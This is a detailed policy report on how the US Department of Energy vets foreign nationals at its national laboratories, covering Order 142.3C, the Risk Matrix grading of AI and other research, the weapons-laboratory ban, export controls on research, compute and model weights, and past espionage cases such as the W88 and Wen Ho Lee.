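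Approval lasts at most two years for nationals of sensitive countries, including countries of risk, and for anyone who works on sensitive subjects or in the more secure areas. Other approvals can last up to four years. No approval may outlast the person's legal right to be in the United States.

Researchers must report a new job within 30 days. If a laboratory learns something that changes the risk, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to make a final decision. The order does not require the laboratory to suspend access during the first 30 days.

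DOE also chose not to re-review people who already had access when the new order came out. They will answer the new questions when they next renew, so a Chinese researcher who received a two-year approval in early 2026 may not complete the questionnaire until 2028.

Under Order 142.3C, once a laboratory has approved a foreign employee for a particular assignment, that employee may discuss unclassified work with staff at other laboratories, as long as the discussion is part of the assignment. The employee needs separate approval to enter their sites. The order has no matching rule for an AI agent that searches another laboratory's files on the employee's behalf.

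### Hosts and supervisors

Every foreign national has a host, an employee who is responsible for what the visitor does and must understand the work. The host explains the conditions of access and reports anything suspicious.

A foreign national may act as a host only if DOE or the contractor employs them. Nationals of countries of risk may not host one another or anyone from another sensitive country. If the laboratory follows this rule, a Chinese employee cannot bring in a Chinese delegation, which is the situation that worried Paul Dabbar.

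DOE requires a "reasonable" limit on how many foreign nationals one person hosts, but lets each laboratory set the number. A host with fifteen visitors is probably less likely than a host with two to notice if one of them starts asking about a different project.

Nationals of sensitive countries may not directly supervise a contractor's employee who has a security clearance unless a senior DOE official grants a waiver. The waiver lasts two years and does not let the supervisor see classified work.

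### What the Risk Matrix adds

Reviewers must consider the subject as well as the person, and they use the Risk Matrix for unclassified subjects that no other rule protects. The 2026 edition covers quantum technology, high-performance computing, AI, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators. Its restrictions apply only to countries of risk.

DOE grades each topic by colour. Green topics need no extra protection. Yellow topics are on a watch list, and each laboratory sets its own controls for them. Red topics could do significant harm to critical national interests if a laboratory shared them with a country of risk without proper vetting. DOE is mainly concerned here with economic harm. Classification and export controls deal with most military concerns, and they may still bar a Chinese national from working on a green topic.

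Work is classed as red based on what it has already achieved, so an early prototype is usually green or yellow even if a finished version would be worth billions. For red work, the laboratory must write an access plan, name a responsible scientist and monitor the project. Scientists can eventually publish red research, but they must first protect any intellectual property, and the laboratory should notify the DOE office that funded the research.

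The grading depends heavily on judgement. For batteries, for example, the Department of Energy gives two different thresholds for red. In one passage, mature work is graded red when it beats the best existing batteries on at least one measure and matches them on the others. In another, it is graded red earlier, when its results are still approaching those of the best batteries. Two careful reviewers could therefore grade the same battery differently, and the document would support both.

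### Where AI topics fall

The 2025 revision focused on AI. The 2022 edition sorted AI research partly by use, such as facial recognition or drug design. The current edition sorts it into algorithms, data and models, and their colour usually depends on the science researchers apply them to. For instance, a model trained to imitate a battery simulation has the same colour as the battery research.

| Area | Green | Yellow |
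|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Basic research that scientists ordinarily publish | Methods for a yellow field that should save valuable amounts of time, data or energy |
| Data | Data already openly available | Data from a yellow field, and methods that would make such a dataset far larger |
| Models | Imitations of green simulations or experiments | Imitations of yellow ones, and models with yellow output |
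| Agents | Agents that work only in green fields | Agents that explore yellow fields |
| AI in biology | Tests of a model's scientific ability | Tests of the risks it poses, and safeguards against misuse that threatens national security |

The public tables have no red column, so outsiders cannot see which AI topics DOE restricts most. The omission is reasonable because a list of the most valuable projects would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets.

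The text around the tables does reveal some of the red topics. Research that trains a model on restricted data is itself restricted. A security system built from well-known algorithms can be yellow or red if it is close to deployment or sale, because the details would show what the system can detect. In computing, helping a company design an unreleased chip is red, and so is work on a laboratory's own design that could improve performance or energy efficiency by orders of magnitude.

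Several of the yellow entries depend on an "order of magnitude" improvement. The term normally means a factor of ten, but DOE deliberately lets reviewers decide how large the improvement must be, and they may accept a factor of two in one field and require ten in another. If a team at Argonne found a way to train models of a yellow chemical process three times faster, one reviewer might consider that ordinary progress and grade it green, while another might consider it a commercial breakthrough and grade it yellow.

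DOE's general principle is that steady progress in AI is faster when research is public, so controls should be reserved for sudden and lasting advantages. That is sensible but hard to apply in advance. DOE also asks reviewers to watch for models that can do much more than their training data would suggest, but a team may discover this only when the model is finished. By then, a foreign colleague may have worked on it for a year. The guidance for batteries anticipates this problem by saying that when a project turns yellow, its managers should plan how people from countries of risk could move to other projects if it later turns red.

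### The long review for red topics, and a way around it

If a national of a country of risk wants to work on a red topic, the request goes well beyond the laboratory:

1. The laboratory and the head of the local DOE office decide whether the topic is red.
2. The local DOE office decides whether to pursue the request. If it declines, the request ends there.
3. The laboratory explains in writing how the person's work would benefit the United States.
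4. Senior officials at headquarters review the case.
5. The counterintelligence office carries out enhanced vetting, with help from intelligence agencies.
6. The Under Secretary responsible for the laboratory, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

The order sets no deadline for that decision. An Under Secretary may also approve a whole category of requests, such as those under an agreement between governments.

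Researchers who come under a user agreement are exempt from this process at user facilities run by the Office of Science and by DOE's nuclear energy and critical minerals offices, but not at those at the NNSA laboratories. Nationals of countries of risk still need the questionnaire and a completed indices check. For users from other sensitive countries, the check can finish after they arrive.

The exemption probably exists because user facilities handle thousands of short visits, many for experiments whose results the users intend to publish. A six-step review would be excessive for a three-day experiment. However, the exemption depends on the type of agreement, not the research topic. Some user facilities are supercomputing centres, so a Chinese national could receive computing time for a project that would need an Under Secretary's approval if they did it as a laboratory employee.

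The Department of Energy warns that large allocations of time on the fastest computers can give a competitive advantage even if the calculations are not sensitive. It recommends some background screening of foreign users and reports that such screening is in place for all its high-performance computers. But screening only the person is a weaker safeguard than also asking whether the United States wants to share the project.

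### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Congress has taken away most of this discretion at the NNSA laboratories. Section 3112 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 added the ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to an older law. Before then, the weapons laboratories could admit nationals of sensitive countries to non-public areas after a background review, according to the notes in PolicyRisk's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*. A 1999 act introduced the review requirement and a temporary moratorium on such visitors. Congress removed the moratorium from the law in 2013.

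The ban took effect on 15 April 2025 and covers both citizens of the four countries and agents of their governments. It applies to the three NNSA laboratories, plants that make nuclear weapons and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. Belarus is not one of the four, although it is a country of risk. The ban also does not apply to a Canadian born in Shanghai, unless that person is acting for one of the four governments.

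According to PolicyRisk, which reproduces the current law, the ban leaves DOE free to admit:

- permanent residents of the United States
- inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency
- people taking part in exchanges on nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another binding agreement
- visitors to parts of a site that do not directly support the NNSA's work

The last exemption could matter at facilities that do both weapons research and basic science. Ambrose reported that Congress's explanatory statement allows DOE to partition such facilities, and named Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to fuse hydrogen, as an example.

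DOE can waive the ban for an individual, but it must notify Congress at least 30 days before the person enters. The Secretary must certify that admitting the person is in the interest of national security and that the person will see no classified or restricted data. The Secretary must also have consulted other agencies about reducing the risk, and the background review must have found no undisclosed links to the military or intelligence services of the four countries.

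Ison told Congress in July 2026 that everyone covered by the ban at the three laboratories had lost access except three people with waivers. Waivers are therefore rare, but he did not say how many people lost access.

Order 142.3C describes the ban more broadly than the law does. It calls the prohibition "absolute" and applies it to any citizen of the four countries, without mentioning permanent residents. It also refers to "any facility" of the three laboratories, although the law covers only facilities that directly support the NNSA's work. DOE probably intends to follow the law, since the order cites Section 3112 as its authority. But the law permits DOE to admit permanent residents without requiring it to. A cautious official who reads only the order might turn away a Chinese chemist with a green card, even though Congress exempted permanent residents from the ban.

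### What Congress changed in fiscal 2026

The access rule barely changed the following year. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the country's atomic energy defence laws to a different part of the US Code. The notes in PolicyRisk show that the only changes to the ban's text were four removed headings and realigned margins.

The ban had been in force for eight months when The Washington Times (2025) reported it as new. The law explicitly exempts inspections, but the newspaper said the ban covered international inspectors from the four countries. The newspaper also listed a duty to tell Congress about serious counterintelligence failures, but a similar duty appears in govinfo's record of the 1999 act. Other measures in the article, including polygraph tests for suspects in DOE counterintelligence investigations, may also be older laws with new section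 numbers.

Senator Marco Rubio had proposed a similar ban for all 17 laboratories, according to Ambrose, but Congress did not adopt it. In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress instead told DOE to assess the counterintelligence risk from foreign visitors throughout the system, which DOE does under Order 142.3C. Congress thus chose a ban for three laboratories and case-by-case review for the other fourteen. Several newer bills would reverse that choice.

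### Outside jobs, counterintelligence staff and grants

Order 142.3C does not cover an American physicist who secretly works for a Chinese university. DOE deals with such cases through Order 486.1, which contains its 2019 ban on joining talent recruitment programmes. Ison explained that Order 486.1 also restricts other activities that foreign governments sponsor.

DOE defines a talent recruitment programme broadly, as any effort that a foreign government organises, manages or funds, even indirectly, to recruit scientists or students of any nationality. The job may be part-time, and payment can be free travel, an honorary title or a promise of money later. This breadth is useful because a recruiter can easily offer a visiting professorship instead of a salary. But some programmes tell their members to conceal their participation, so the rule depends on someone discovering undisclosed members.

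DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence does part of that job through staff at field offices across the laboratories. They arrange indices checks, advise on requests, brief hosts before a visit, question them afterwards, and investigate possible foreign threats. When they review a request, they must consult a list of organisations that DOE suspects of collecting information for foreign governments. Ison said that DOE had also tested and begun using a new method for assessing the threat from each visitor, but he did not say how often it had changed a decision.

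Grants need a separate review because much of the research DOE pays for takes place outside the laboratories. Universities lead most of the Genesis projects DOE selected in July 2026, and a Chinese student on one of those projects may never need access to a laboratory. According to Ison, the department's Research, Technology and Economic Security Office reviews such projects in three phases.

Before DOE publishes a call for proposals, the office checks that it includes suitable security requirements, with fewer for early-stage academic research than for a large energy project. When applications arrive, the office looks at each researcher's foreign funding, patents, collaborators and links to talent programmes or foreign militaries. In riskier fields, researchers may have to disclose up to ten years of foreign connections. For companies, the office also examines ownership, joint ventures and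 suppliers. Once a project starts, the recipient must report changes in staff, ownership or foreign ties, and the office continues its checks.

The office only makes recommendations, which the programme funding the research can weigh against the work's scientific value. The review also relies heavily on what applicants disclose. Ison acknowledged that universities vary in how well they understand foreign exploitation of research, and said DOE was reviewing its whole approach to research security, including who is responsible for what.

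### One researcher, three requests

A hypothetical battery chemist, a Chinese citizen working at an American university on a temporary visa, makes three requests. The first is for time on Argonne's X-ray source to study a new electrode. The second is for a job at Oak Ridge on a battery-design AI model that reviewers there have graded red. The third is for a day at Livermore to meet other battery researchers.

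| | Beam time at Argonne | AI project at Oak Ridge | Visit to Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Questionnaire and indices check before she arrives | The same, plus enhanced vetting | Background review before any waiver |
| Review for red topics | Exempt, if she has a user agreement | Full review | Irrelevant unless she gets a waiver |
| Who decides | Usually the laboratory, under delegated authority | The Under Secretary or a designee | Congress has barred her, but DOE can grant a waiver |
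| Likely outcome | Approval | Uncertain, and slow | Refusal |

At Argonne, scientific reviewers accept a Chinese applicant's proposal without considering her nationality. The laboratory then enters her answers in FACTS and chooses a host, who cannot be another Chinese national. She will probably get access if the indices check finds nothing, but she may lose her slot on the machine if the check takes too long.

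The most likely mistake at Argonne is to overlook something. Suppose a visiting researcher fails to disclose a small grant from a Chinese provincial government because she forgot it or thought it unimportant. The indices check may not reveal it, and an overworked host might not notice if she starts asking about someone else's experiment. The type of agreement also affects how much review she needs. If she came as a guest of an Argonne scientist, without a user agreement, and their battery research was red, she would need the full review to work on the same machine.

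At Oak Ridge, the decision depends almost entirely on the colour reviewers give the model. If they had graded it yellow, the laboratory could probably have approved the foreign national itself. Because they graded it red, the local DOE office can reject her request before anyone in Washington sees it. If the office supports her, the laboratory has to argue that her skills are worth the risk, and the Under Secretary may still refuse. Officials have a reason to be too strict, because one who wrongly approves her might face a congressional hearing, while few people would hear about a wrongful refusal.

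Oak Ridge could instead split the project into parts and hire her for a green one, if it can keep her away from the restricted data. She could also stay at her university and apply for time on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer as a user. A user agreement would not give her access to the laboratory's restricted data, but she could train a similar model on her own data without going through the review for red topics.

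Livermore has to refuse her unless the meeting is in a public area or in a part of the site that does not directly support the NNSA's work. DOE is unlikely to seek a waiver for a one-day visit, since that would require a certification to Congress. If she became a permanent resident, the law would allow Livermore to admit her after a review, although the wording of Order 142.3C might make the laboratory's staff hesitate.

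The ban restricts where she can go much more than whom she can talk to. If Oak Ridge hired her, she could apparently discuss her assigned unclassified work with the Livermore researchers by video without a new request.

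## Export controls on laboratory research

A foreign national approved to work at a laboratory may still need a licence to see a particular file. Export controls apply on top of DOE's access rules, and other departments write most of them. DOE's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives guidance on the previous access order, says that DOE follows Commerce and State department regulations without repeating them in its own orders. Laboratories therefore work with two sets of rules, which sometimes treat the same person or research differently.

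### The three regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Almost anything in the United States that no other agency controls is "subject to the EAR", but an exporter needs a licence only if the regulations require one for that item, destination, user or purpose. Most ordinary goods can go to most countries without a licence.

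The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, military equipment, related technical data, and help given to foreigners in making or using such items.

DOE runs the third regime, known as Part 810 after its place in the federal regulations. DOE's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* says the regime controls unclassified nuclear technology and assistance under the Atomic Energy Act. It covers uranium enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and the reprocessing of spent fuel. Civilian power reactors are included because their spent fuel contains plutonium. The rule does not cover fusion reactors as such. According to DOE's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers the steam generator in a pressurised-water reactor but not a turbine outside the containment building.

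| | EAR | ITAR | Part 810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Commerce Department (BIS) | State Department | DOE, through the NNSA |
| Covers | Dual-use goods, software and technology | Military equipment, technical data and services | Nuclear technology and assistance |
| Nationality that counts | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship held now or in the past, and current permanent residency | All current citizenships and permanent residencies |
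| Research exclusion | Research intended for publication | Publishable research at accredited universities | Research whose results scientists ordinarily publish |

All three exempt permanent residents of the United States, whom DOE's access order treats as foreign nationals.

Because the rules treat nationality differently, the same disclosure can count as an export to different countries. If a laboratory shows controlled technology to a Canadian who was born in Shanghai and formally gave up Chinese citizenship, Commerce treats it as an export to Canada, and DOE would generally do the same under Part 810. The State Department would treat it as an export to China as well as Canada, and its policy is to refuse arms licences for China. Under Order 142.3C, the same person is still a national of a country of risk.

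The ITAR's research exclusion is also narrower than the others. It refers to universities, so a laboratory run by a contractor cannot safely assume that it applies. This makes little difference for most AI research, but it could matter for work on military explosives or missile guidance.

### How a conversation becomes an export

Under the EAR, a deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines release to include letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology, and exchanging it in speech or writing. Discussing controlled technology with a Chinese national at a US laboratory could therefore count as an export to China.

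"Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Instructions for making a controlled part from a material would probably qualify, but a measurement of how that material behaves may not. If the information qualifies, the laboratory has to find its entry on the Commerce Control List and check whether that entry requires a licence for the person's country. Employing a Chinese citizen does not in itself require a licence. As DOE explains for Part 810, the obligation begins when the employer needs to transfer controlled technology to the employee.

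The EAR's deemed export rule applies to source code, which programmers can read, but not to object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. A Chinese physicist at Oak Ridge could run a compiled simulation program without a licence even if reading its source code would require one. Sending the compiled program to Beijing, or carrying it there on a laptop, would be an ordinary export. The EAR's exemption for strongly encrypted files does not apply to files that someone deliberately stores in China.

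An administrator who knows that sharing a password will release controlled technology needs the same authorisation as for sharing the technology itself. BIS applies the licence requirement to "any act causing the 'release'" of technology, which is broad enough to cover an AI agent with excessive permissions. Such an agent's summary of a controlled file could be an unlicensed export even if no employee opened the file.

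### The exclusion for fundamental research

Most scientists at the laboratories rarely need an export licence, because export controls exclude much of what they produce. DOE considers much of its laboratories' unclassified work to be fundamental research, as defined in the 1985 directive NSDD-189.

The EAR's version starts with the directive's test, that researchers ordinarily publish such results, and adds two conditions. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and they must intend to publish the particular technology or software. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* makes clear that a journal does not have to accept the work.

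Laboratories usually review papers before their staff can publish them. Under the EAR, research at a federally funded centre, such as a national laboratory, still qualifies as fundamental research if this review is part of an appropriate system for controlling what its scientists release. A sponsor may also check a draft solely to make sure that it does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information.

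The exclusion covers what the research produces but not everything that goes into it. If a team uses a controlled simulation code for fundamental research, the code remains controlled. The team's results also become subject to the EAR if the laboratory later decides to keep them confidential, perhaps because a company wants to license them.

A scientist may lawfully publish a result and yet break the law by giving a foreign colleague the unpublished code behind it. The EAR do not cover published information, whoever reads it. The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript or dataset sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers, provided the senders intend to make it public if it is accepted. But a paper on a new alloy may leave out the furnace settings and the software used to find them. If the laboratory intends to keep those to itself, publishing the paper does not make them public. The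 laboratory could then send a Chinese co-author the draft without a licence but might still need one to share the furnace settings.

How the law treats information depends heavily on what the researchers plan to do with it, so two identical pieces of code can have different legal status. DOE's guidance on its access order sensibly requires evidence of the plan. A laboratory can treat information as intended for publication only if it has taken and recorded a specific step towards releasing it, such as including a publication requirement in the funding agreement.

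If DOE grades a project red on its Risk Matrix and limits foreign participation, that limit counts as a specific national security control under the EAR. The results then qualify as fundamental research only once the laboratory has satisfied the control and the researchers are free to publish. Until then, any technology in the results that is on the control list could require a licence.

### Chips and computing time

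Deemed exports cover technology and source code, not hardware. A Chinese national in Illinois may therefore use an advanced chip that would need a licence to be shipped to Shanghai, as long as using it does not reveal how to design or make it. Chip companies, however, usually protect their plans for unreleased chips with confidentiality agreements, and DOE warns that even a forecast of how fast software will run on such a chip can reveal features of its design.

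Computing time is also largely uncontrolled. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider also does not have to ask about the customer's nationality. However, manuals or technical help that are not public can count as technology. An American who knows that the service will directly help someone build certain weapons, or is aware that this is highly probable, needs a licence.

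Argonne and Oak Ridge check the nationality of remote users under DOE's access order. Export law alone would allow a Chinese researcher with an approved account to train a model on thousands of chips, unless the work released controlled technology or served a prohibited purpose.

Commerce narrowed its position in November 2026, but mainly for data centres abroad. BIS's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers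 it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

Argonne's planned machines are far above this threshold, but the rule hardly affects them because delivering chips to Illinois is not an export and a Chinese citizen at an American university does not count as a company headquartered in China. Another law firm, Wiley, concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows but does not eliminate the old exemption for remote computing. The rule is more likely to affect laboratories indirectly, if a company partner in the Genesis Mission also serves Chinese customers from data centres overseas.

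In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The more such chips China can buy, the less it gains from secretly using American-owned ones.

### The short life of the control on weights

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control model weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted open models. Exporters were to begin complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

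That same month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the provisions stayed in the regulations, and an official copy from August 2026 still contained the entry for weights. Morrison Foerster noted that companies could not be sure which parts of the rule remained valid. The November 2026 interim rule removed the entry for weights, which BIS had never enforced, about 18 months after the announcement.

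Export controls can still apply to some model weights after the repeal. Weights that their owner has published are outside the EAR, but before sharing unpublished weights, a laboratory has to consider whether doing so would release technology that another rule controls. For example, a model that has learned the design of a controlled jet engine part might reproduce that design when prompted. The regulations give no method for deciding when weights contain such technology, so the safe course is still to treat unpublished weights like the data used to train them.

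### A worked example: fine-tuning a model on reactor data

Suppose a team at Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy, downloads an open language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on simulations of a reactor core. The team wants the model to predict how the core responds when an operator changes the power. One team member is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa who is approved for unclassified work.

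The answers depend on where the reactor design comes from. In one version, the team simulates a generic reactor from textbooks and plans to publish everything. In the other, a company pays for the project and supplies confidential details of its new reactor.

| Item | Generic reactor, all for publication | Company's confidential reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | She can help write it | She can see only drafts without controlled details |
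| Simulation code | Open to her if the team wrote it and will release it | Authorisation needed |
| Training data | Open to her | Authorisation needed |
| Fine-tuned weights | Open to her if the team will release them | Best treated like the data |
| Computer access | Allowed | Allowed, but not to controlled files |

Most of this falls under Part 810, because the information concerns a reactor core. The EAR covers the general-purpose training software, though much of that software is already public. The ITAR would apply only if the reactor were for a warship.

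DOE considered a case in which a university modelled a proposed reactor with a foreign-owned company and planned to publish all the results. It counted as fundamental research. Under DOE's Part 810 rules, however, such research is no longer exempt if the contract lets the company review the results and remove what it wants to keep as a trade secret. The Commerce Department allows a sponsor to check for confidential information that it supplied, so research with a similar review clause could be exempt under Commerce's rules but not under DOE's.

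If the team writes a new simulation program and intends to release it, the Chinese physicist can work on it from the beginning. An unpublished reactor code borrowed from another laboratory is an input to the research, and publishing the team's results would not exempt that code from export controls. Part 810 has no equivalent of the EAR's exemption for compiled programs, so the laboratory should not assume that she may run a controlled code just because she cannot read its source code.

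Simulations of the textbook reactor are exempt because the team will publish them. But DOE warns that even an analysis of public information may be controlled if it is unpublished. If the team decided halfway through to keep its best simulations for a future commercial product, she might lose access to data she had helped produce.

Fine-tuning a public model does not make the original controlled, but the new weights must be assessed separately. Even the abandoned 2025 entry would not have covered them, because it exempted open models and applied only to very large ones. The question under Part 810 is whether the weights would give her controlled reactor technology. If she could get the correct dimensions of the company's fuel assembly by asking the model, then letting her query it would be a transfer, even if she never received the weights.

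The foreign researcher may use the laboratory's processors, but her account must not have access to the company's folders. DOE applies Part 810 when a job gives a foreign national "physical or electronic access" to reactor design or operating information. This appears to be stricter than the EAR, under which technology is released only if something reveals it to the person. An incorrect permission that nobody used might therefore not count as a release under the EAR.

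Showing her any controlled items in the company's version would be an export to China. China is not on DOE's list of countries that qualify for general authorisation, so the laboratory would need specific permission from the Secretary of Energy. Wilful violations can lead to prison.

The rules may differ if DOE funds and directs the project. DOE does not count itself as a "person" under Part 810, so it needs no authorisation for its own exports of nuclear technology. It must still oversee such activities at the laboratories and ensure they fit US policy on security and nonproliferation. This suggests that DOE could approve some sharing within its own programmes without the formal application that a private company would need, but not that the contractor running the laboratory may decide alone.

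### Are the controls too narrow or too wide?

Critics often complain that control lists lag behind technology, and the history of remote computing supports them. Commerce decided in 2009 that computing capacity was not an export and did not restrict large overseas services until 2026. When it announced the change, BIS (2026) acknowledged that advances in cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use American chips from outside the restricted countries. DOE commissioned the Risk Matrix in 2018 to fill similar gaps at its own laboratories.

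Defenders can reply that a control list has to be somewhat slow, because companies and scientists need measurable thresholds before they risk a penalty. The government abandoned the rule on weights within four months, which shows what can happen otherwise. BIS can also place a new item in a temporary category while it decides how to classify it. The lag is a serious problem for chip exporters, but it matters less at the laboratories, where DOE can refuse someone access to a project without waiting for Commerce to list the technology.

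Other critics object to the fundamental research exclusion itself, because it applies regardless of how valuable a method is or how long the paper takes to appear. Researchers who discover a method may explain it to a visitor from a Chinese institute the same day, provided they intend to publish it.

The main defence of this gap in export law is that American scientists will get the published result too, and that the government can classify work it considers too dangerous to share. The visitor still gets a head start, however. DOE can reduce that head start at a laboratory by grading the work red, which it cannot do for a university project that it neither funds nor hosts. The laboratories are therefore better protected than they would be by export law alone, at least where reviewers grade the work correctly.

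Universities worry more about controls that go too far. The University of California told its campuses that they would normally have to decline or end a DOE award if the department refused to let a foreign national take part. Its guidance, which Berkeley Lab publishes, was written for an earlier version of the access order. It allowed rare exceptions, such as for a known terrorist, but only if DOE gave its reasons. The university was protecting both its rules against discrimination and the exclusion its researchers rely on.

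Commerce's BIS partly reassured the university on the second point by confirming that research under government security controls can still count as fundamental once those controls have been satisfied, although someone must check for controlled inputs. Limited restrictions on a few projects therefore need not end the exclusion. The guidance does not give the number of awards the university refused, so it is better evidence of which restrictions universities will not accept than of how much research they have lost.

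Controls on all unpublished research would be much more disruptive. Scientists often do not know how a result could be used when they first discuss it, and many results turn out to be wrong. A laboratory would have to classify each result and check the nationality of everyone in the room before colleagues could check it for mistakes.

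## What spy cases and prosecutions show

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb while helping to develop it at Los Alamos. He was a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, and he arrived in 1944 with Britain's team of scientists. American codebreakers later found evidence against him in Soviet messages, but their work was too secret to use in court. The British prosecution relied on his confession, and without it he might never have stood trial. In 1950 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

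Few cases since then have been as clear. In some, the evidence of a loss is strong, but nobody knows who was responsible. In others, prosecutors charged someone but could not show that anything had reached a foreign government.

### China and the American warheads

The two best-known losses to China are of the first kind. One concerned a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, the neutron bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair last updated in 2006, China reportedly stole data on an American neutron bomb from Livermore in the late 1970s or early 1980s and tested its own in 1988. A Livermore scientist lost his job after a two-year investigation, but prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge him.

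The other concerned the W88, a small, advanced warhead carried by the Trident II submarine missile. In 1995 an informant approached the CIA outside China with secret Chinese documents containing design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads. It turned out that Chinese intelligence was directing the informant, and it is still unclear why China would reveal a theft. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox suggested several possible motives, including deterring the United States from intervening in a crisis and starting a spy hunt that would drive Chinese students home.

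Cox's committee published its findings in May 1999. A month earlier, the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) had summarised a separate study by the intelligence agencies and weapons designers from the three NNSA laboratories. People often cite the two together, but they differ considerably.

| | Cox committee | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What China obtained | Classified information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on US ballistic missiles | Basic design information on several modern re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, and various design concepts |
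| How China obtained it | Mainly theft, helped by publications and contact with scientists | Espionage, scientific contacts, conferences, leaks to the press, declassified papers and China's own work, in unknown proportions |
| Effect on Chinese weapons | A leap from 1950s designs to modern ones within a few years | Probably faster development, but no new weapons deployed so far |

Both groups concluded that China had obtained nuclear secrets by espionage. The disagreement is over how much China gained from it. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that American experts could not establish how much China had stolen, or whether it had obtained documents or only picked up careless remarks at conferences.

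The intelligence agencies' version is more credible. An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it and agreed, as did a presidential advisory board under former Senator Warren Rudman. The board rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly copied the W88. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*, Cox's committee had also relied heavily on the more alarming of two Energy Department experts who contradicted each other.

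Outside critics went further. In *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found the allegations of nuclear theft largely unsupported. He argued that if China fielded new weapons, nobody could tell how much theft, published science or Chinese designers had contributed to them. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for Cox's committee, replied that its important findings rested on classified evidence. That is a fair answer to a critic without access to the evidence, but the intelligence agencies also had classified evidence and were much more cautious than the committee.

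China denied the thefts and said it had developed its weapons itself. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, thought this was largely true. They told him that China had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s but, for lack of supercomputers, had not made them work until a test in 1992. The Chinese scientists had an obvious reason to play down any theft, but their account fits one of the committee's concerns, that stolen American codes and test data, used with fast computers, would reduce China's need for further tests.

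Investigators never established where the W88 information came from. The FBI first concentrated on Los Alamos. By late 1999, it had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organisations that assembled the finished weapon, possibly Sandia, its contractor Lockheed Martin, or the Navy. After a long struggle to translate 13,000 pages of Chinese documents, intelligence agencies concluded that China had taken more missile technology than nuclear secrets, and the inquiry moved largely to the Pentagon and its contractors. The W88 case is therefore good evidence that China spied successfully, but it reveals little about security at any particular laboratory.

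People still overstate the official findings. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a letter from Republican senators who wanted to bar Chinese nationals from the laboratories. The article attributed to the CIA the claim that the United States lost secrets on all its deployed warheads to spying in the 1990s. Cox's committee concluded something close to that, but the CIA's published findings were much more limited. The CIA also concluded that China's collection effort had begun by the late 1970s.

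### Wen Ho Lee

The FBI settled early on one suspect in the W88 case, Wen Ho Lee. Lee was a Taiwan-born American citizen who had spent 20 years at Los Alamos, where he worked on codes that simulate nuclear explosions. He had telephoned the Livermore suspect in 1982. In 1988, during a Los Alamos-approved visit to a Chinese weapons institute, two Chinese weapons scientists came to his hotel room and asked about the detonation points in a warhead. Lee later said he had declined to discuss the subject, but he did not report the incident for ten years. But he had also helped the FBI with its Livermore inquiry, and his wife had informed the bureau about Chinese visitors.

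Lee passed a polygraph test in December 1998, and the FBI's Albuquerque office doubted that he was the source. In March 1999, after the case reached the newspapers, agents falsely told him he had failed the test, threatened him with electrocution and demanded that he confess to espionage. He maintained his innocence, and Los Alamos fired him the next day.

By then the FBI had searched Lee's office and found that he had copied weapons simulation codes from the secure network to an open one, and from there to portable tapes. Investigators eventually counted ten tapes, seven of them missing. Lee said they were backups in case the computers crashed or the laboratory changed its system again. Other employees said that moving files between the networks was common.

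In December 1999, a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. Prosecutors alleged that he had intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, but did not accuse him of giving anything to anyone. When the judge made them name the countries, they listed eight. Besides China, these included Switzerland and Australia, where they said Lee had considered looking for work in 1993.

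Judge James Parker initially refused bail. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement, shackled for much of the time and without outdoor exercise.

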